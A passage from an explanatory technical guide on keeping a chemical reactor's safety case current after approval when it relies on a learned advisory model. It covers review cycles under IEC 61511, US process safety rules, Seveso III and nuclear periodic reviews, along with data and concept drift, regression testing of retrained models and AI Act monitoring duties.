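This is a large improvement for a few days' work. But a 3.4% chance that the model always fails adds 0.034 to the expected PFD, almost seven times the target of 0.005. The owner needs either evidence from outside the simulator to reduce the remaining doubt, such as recordings of real cooling failures, or an independent trip that meets the target without the model.

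## How is a safety concept kept current after approval?

Recordings of real cooling failures or an independent trip may resolve the assessor's remaining doubts about the reactor's model, but only for the plant as it is on the day of the assessment. Afterwards, technicians replace sensors, suppliers change raw materials and the developer retrains the model. Any of these changes can invalidate a safety concept that was correct when it was approved.

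### What a plant has instead of one certificate

A plant usually has several approvals that cover different things, rather than a single certificate that expires. A device certificate covers a product, such as a pressure transmitter, and states which safety integrity level (SIL) it suits. The certificate's end date usually limits how long the manufacturer may sell new units under it. The certificate does not cover how an owner installs, tests or repairs the device.

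An operating permit, a public authority's permission to run the plant, often has no end date, but the authority can attach conditions or withdraw it. For nuclear sites, the EU's nuclear safety directive (2014) requires the assessment behind a licence to be specific to the site and the installation.

The owner writes the safety report to explain to the authority how the site prevents major accidents. In a functional safety assessment, which is narrower, a team with at least one senior member from outside the project judges whether the safety functions achieve the risk reduction assumed in the safety concept.

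Recertification can mean any scheduled re-examination that confirms, changes or withdraws one of these approvals, whatever the law calls it.

### The review cycles

| Examination | What it covers | Regular interval | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof test | Whether the trip's sensors, logic and valves still work | Set by the PFD calculation, often one year | Repair or replacement of a part |
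| Functional safety assessment (IEC 61511) | Whether the safety system achieves its targets and people run it as the design assumes | Periodic during operation, with no fixed number of years | Modification of the safety system |
| US process hazard analysis | Whether the hazard analysis matches the current process | 5 years | Each change needs its own safety review |
| EU safety report | Whether the owner has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures | 5 years | Major accident, new facts, new technical knowledge |
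| Nuclear periodic safety review | The whole plant, compared with current standards | Typically 10 years | Licence renewal, restart after a long shutdown |

A proof test looks for failures that stay hidden until a demand. Suppose the reactor's feed valves stick 0.005 times a year. With a yearly test, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, which contributes 0.0025 to the trip's PFD of 0.005. If the owner extends the test interval to three years, the contribution rises to 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075. This raises the trip's PFD to 0.01 and the runaway frequency to twice the tolerable level.

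IEC 61511 sets out five stages for functional safety assessments:

1. after the hazard analysis, once the safety requirements exist
2. after the design of the safety system
3. after installation and validation, before the hazard is present
4. after the plant has gained some experience of operation and maintenance
5. after a modification, and before decommissioning

The 2016 edition also requires periodic assessments during operation, to check that people still operate and maintain the system as its designers assumed. For the reactor's adviser, one such assumption is that the crew keeps responding to the ordinary alarm.

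The US regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires a team to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. At least one team member must be an employee with experience of that process. The US workplace safety agency OSHA (2019) confirmed in a letter to a company that a long shutdown does not delay or restart the five-year period. The owner must certify every year that the operating procedures are current, and retrain operators at least every three years.

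The EU's Seveso III directive (2012) also requires a review at least every five years for the safety reports of sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances. The owner must also review the report after a major accident, or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from near misses. The authority can ask for such a review and can prohibit the site's continued use. Britain's regulation on the *Review of safety reports* has the same five-year limit and similar triggers.

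Nuclear reviews are broader and less frequent. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), describes a comprehensive review typically every ten years, and the EU's nuclear directive requires one at least every ten years. A draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, divides the work into 14 safety factors, including ageing, hazard analysis, human factors and emergency planning. The review may take up to three years.

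A safety report can be updated on time and still be wrong. Gewerbeaufsichtsamt Hildesheim's *Checkliste für die Überprüfung von Sicherheitsberichten* (2022), a checklist for inspectors in Lower Saxony, covers whether the report is less than five years old and includes the latest known change. According to the checklist, ticking the boxes does not confirm that the report is correct, because only a site inspection can show whether it matches the plant. Feakins and colleagues cite an older complaint about safety case "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens after approval.

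### Why a fixed cycle is too slow for a learned model

The IAEA draft justifies the ten-year interval by what is likely to change in that time, such as standards, staff, management, the surroundings and the condition of ageing equipment. Most of these change gradually, but a learned model can become unreliable as soon as a technician fits a new sensor.

If such a change comes at a random point in a five-year cycle, the next review is 2.5 years away on average. With 0.1 cooling failures a year, there is a 78% chance that none occurs in that time, so there will probably be no sign that anything is wrong. If the crew relies on the adviser so much that they miss three in ten losses of cooling, the runaway frequency stays at three times the tolerable level until the review.

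The yearly proof test does little to keep the safety concept current. A frozen model gives the same outputs for stored test inputs as it did last year, so the test shows that the software is intact but not that its outputs still fit the plant. If the developer retrains the model every three months, 20 versions go into service between reviews held five years apart.

### Data drift and concept drift

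The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs no longer resemble the training data, from concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the correct output changes.

#### A replacement sensor

The text gives a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as one example of data drift. Suppose the reactor's cooling water normally enters the jacket at 20 °C and leaves at 26 °C. If a new outlet sensor reads 1.5 degrees too high, the temperature rise appears to be 7.5 degrees instead of 6. The adviser then overestimates the heat removed by a quarter.

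Suppose the adviser in effect warns when heat removal falls below 70% of normal, a difference of 4.2 degrees at a constant water flow. If the jacket gradually fouls, the warning comes only when the true difference has fallen to 2.7 degrees, or 45% of normal. No reading leaves its usual range, because the water temperature varies by more than 1.5 degrees between summer and winter.

The change may not appear in the paperwork either. The US rule requires a safety review for equipment changes, but it exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the design specification. If the specification allows an error of two degrees, the new sensor qualifies. The owner can prevent this by testing how much error the model can tolerate in each signal and writing those limits into the specification.

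#### A new catalyst

Suppose the owner switches to a cheaper catalyst that makes the reaction half as fast at 80 °C. At the same feed rate, the unreacted material in the vessel doubles from 10% to 20% of the full charge. If cooling fails, the mixture could reach 80 + 225 × 0.20 = 125 °C even if the operator stops the feed at once, exceeding the vessel's limit of 120 °C.

The readings hardly show this. Once the unreacted amount has levelled off, the mixture reacts as fast as the feed arrives, so it gives off heat at the same rate with either catalyst. The adviser receives normal readings for temperature, feed and heat removal, and reports a low risk. A program that compares inputs with the training data would detect little difference, because the readings are the same and only their meaning has changed. The conventional trip doesn't protect against this drift either, because it only stops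 the feed.

The US rule covers a change of catalyst because it applies to process chemicals. But a supplier can alter a formulation under the same product name, and then nobody files a change request.

#### Detecting drift

Some drift detectors track whether the model's errors increase. Runaways are too rare to show such an increase, but the developer can also have the model forecast a quantity that the plant will soon measure, such as the vessel temperature in five minutes. A growing forecast error would suggest that the sensors or the chemistry have changed.

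A heat balance is another check. It calculates the unreacted amount as the amount fed minus the amount accounted for by the heat removed. This would reveal the new catalyst if the sensors are right, but if the catalyst change and the sensor fault happen together, they partly hide each other. Suppose the crew has fed 50% of the charge, of which 30 percentage points have reacted and 20 have not. The faulty sensor makes the reacted share appear to be 37.5%, so the balance shows only 12.5% unreacted. The calculated margin is about 12 degrees, while the true margin is minus 5. Technicians therefore have to calibrate the sensors against an independent instrument, however good the software is.

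### A model update, step by step

Suppose the owner plans the change of catalyst properly and wants a version of the adviser that can handle it.

1. The process engineer writes a change request. Before any change, the US rule requires the owner to address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. The old catalyst stays in use for now.
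2. The engineers analyse the impact. Under IEC 61511, a modification that could affect safety sends them back to the earliest affected phase of the safety system's life, which is the hazard analysis in this case. They find that halving the feed rate brings the unreacted share back to about 10%. This limit protects the vessel, which no retraining could do.
3. The developer retrains the model with data from the new catalyst. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, so the developer stores the data, their order, the training program and the finished model under version control.
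4. The developer repeats the old tests and adds new ones, using cases that did not influence the training.
5. A process engineer compares the explanations of the old and new versions.
6. The owner revises the safety case. Every piece of evidence from the old version needs either a repeat or a reason why it still holds.
7. The independent assessor examines the change. The US rule also requires training for the affected operators before start-up, and a pre-startup safety review if the change is significant enough to alter the recorded process safety information.
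8. The owner installs the new version between batches, checks it with stored inputs and releases it, or goes back to the old one.

The regression tests in step 4 need to compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version missed four of 1,000 simulated cooling failures and the new one misses three. The total has improved, but if the old version caught those three, the new version has three new faults. Adelard expects this pattern because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change in the data. In conventional software, engineers can show relatively easily that a correction has not introduced faults elsewhere. Adelard concludes that any change to a learned model's training inputs is likely to require complete revalidation.

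Reinstalling the old version of the adviser after a failed update is safe only if the plant also returns to the old catalyst. The old model does not account for the new catalyst, so it would be wrong for the material in the vessel. The rollback plan should instead be to switch the adviser off, keep the feed limit and the ordinary alarm, and return to the old catalyst if the hazard analysis requires it.

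### Comparing explanations before and after

The engineer compares the two versions by running the same attribution method on the same recorded situations, with the same baseline readings. If the baseline changes with the catalyst, the attributions change even where the model's behaviour stays the same.

The engineer also has to know how much attributions vary for no important reason. The developer can measure this by retraining the old version, perhaps five times, with the same data in a different order each time. If heat removal accounts for between 33% and 47% of the total attribution in these five models, a new version with 38% is unremarkable, but one with 12% needs an explanation.

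Suppose the new version does have 12%, but the largest share has moved to the inlet temperature of the cooling water. The engineer checks the training data and finds that every batch with the new catalyst dates from January or February. The model has learned to use cold water as a sign of the new catalyst, so in July it would process new-catalyst batches as if they contained the old one. If all the test batches also came from the winter, the regression tests would not have revealed this.

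Not every change is a fault. For example, if the reaction is slower, the model should give more weight to how much has been fed and how much heat has come out. The engineer should write down the expected changes before seeing the results, because almost any pattern is easy to justify afterwards.

An unchanged pattern is much weaker evidence. In the two-signal example, the score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, with 56% of the rise due to temperature and 44% to coolant flow. Suppose retraining shrinks every effect to 30% of its former size. The percentages stay the same, but the score reaches only 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34. With a warning threshold of 0.35, the new version never warns. Comparing the absolute values would reveal this fault, but not a fault in situations the engineer did not include.

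Explanations also cannot detect concept drift in a frozen model. The same readings produce the same estimate and the same attributions before and after the change of catalyst, even though the chemistry has changed. The stable attributions show only that nobody has altered the model.

### Continuous alternatives to periodic review

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in a short 2015 paper with an example from aviation. A dynamic safety case connects its claims to operational data, so that the argument changes when the evidence does. People identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points, analyse the data and respond, for example by adding a protection or withdrawing a claim.

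The reactor's safety case assumes 0.1 cooling failures a year. If two occur in the first three years, the assumption is doubtful, because at that rate the chance of two or more is about 4%. A dynamic safety case would mark the claim for review then instead of waiting for the fifth year. It cannot test the claim about runaways in the same way, because a plant may never have one, so the owner has to monitor the assumptions that claim depends on.

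Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft on autonomous robots, go further and define compliance as a distance:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

One way to keep a safety concept current after approval is to measure how far the system's observed state has moved outside the region of states that the original certification covered. This distance is zero inside the region and is measured along four dimensions: the model, its tested abilities, its performance in operation and its environment. If the distance exceeds an authorised tolerance, a predefined response follows.

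Their most useful distinction is between changes in the robot and changes in its surroundings. If the robot has changed, the response is to restrict, re-examine or suspend it. If its surroundings have gradually changed, the original certification no longer describes the situation, so the response is to recertify the robot or revise the permitted conditions. A new catalyst is a change in the surroundings. For a hazardous reactor, though, recertification alone is too slow, so the owner also has to stop relying on the adviser while it is under way.

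Eide and Holt also make a system's authority easier to remove than to restore. Confirmed deviations automatically restrict it, while a person must approve any expansion. A suspended system first runs in shadow mode, in which people confirm every consequential output, then goes through a supervised trial and an audit. If a confirmed failure led to the recertification, the new tests must include that failure, so a new version cannot pass just because the test set changed.

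They have not tested the framework on real or simulated data and give no thresholds. The distance also depends on what the sensors can observe. With the new catalyst, the readings stay inside the certified region and Δ stays close to zero, even though the vessel would no longer be safe if cooling failed. So the plant still needs a change procedure in which someone reports the new catalyst.

A third approach is to approve certain changes in advance. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their effect on risk. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each.

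A plan for the reactor's adviser could allow retraining on new batches with the same recipe, sensors and signals if the new version passes every test the assessor has agreed to. It should exclude a new catalyst, which changes the hazard analysis, and a higher warning threshold, which could delay warnings. Such a plan suits frequent, similar changes, but the tests must be good enough to replace an assessor's judgement. An owner who has only simulated examples of cooling failures should therefore limit the plan to a narrow range of changes.

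### Monitoring and modification under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to evaluate whether the systems still comply. Eide and Holt present their framework as one way to meet this duty. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the provider about risks. They must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, compared with ten years in the adviser's own requirement.

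The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count, so the Act allows plans like those for medical devices. This exemption applies only under the Act, so a planned update to a model in the reactor's trip would still need an impact analysis and an assessment under IEC 61511.

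Retraining the adviser for an unplanned catalyst would probably be a substantial modification, because it could change the accuracy the provider declared. If the plant owner retrains a supplier's model in this way, the owner becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

Systems already in service in August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an owner could have a legal reason to leave a drifting model as it is. The inspector examining the safety report should ask when the owner last checked the model against the plant, as well as when anyone last changed it.

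### Does continuous updating weaken independent review?

An assessor needs time and a fixed object to examine. If the supplier released a new version of the adviser every month, repeating the 46 operator drills alone would take 552 drills a year. Nobody would do that, so the owner would carry old results over to new versions, and the assessor would come to approve them routinely. Adelard suggests that keeping such a justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates.

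Small losses in performance can also add up over successive updates. If the rule allows each version to detect half a percentage point fewer cooling failures than the one before it, detection could fall from 97% to 92% after ten updates, even though every update met the rule. The owner should therefore compare each version with the last one the assessor examined in full. The IAEA draft gives the cumulative effect of modifications as one reason for periodic reviews, and the same reason applies to software that changes much faster than pipes and pumps.

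The objection is strong against frequent releases but weaker against continuous monitoring. An independent review every five years is of little use if, by the second year, the plant has changed so much that the review no longer describes it. The IAEA draft accepts that continuous programmes can achieve the same results as periodic reviews if their scope, frequency, depth and rigour are appropriate, and adds that they avoid a large backlog of corrections at the end of each cycle.

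For the reactor, the owner could check the heat balance after every batch and withdraw the adviser automatically when the result or the forecast error passes a fixed limit. The assessor would have to approve its return to service. One planned release a year, scheduled alongside the proof tests and drills, would give the assessor a stable version to examine. The five-year review would cover everything that has changed since the last full assessment.

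This arrangement works only if the plant is safe without the adviser. If the owner used the adviser's warnings to justify a cheaper trip system, the reactor has to stop whenever the adviser is out of service. Every drift alarm then interrupts production, and the people who set the alarm limits will be under pressure to widen them.
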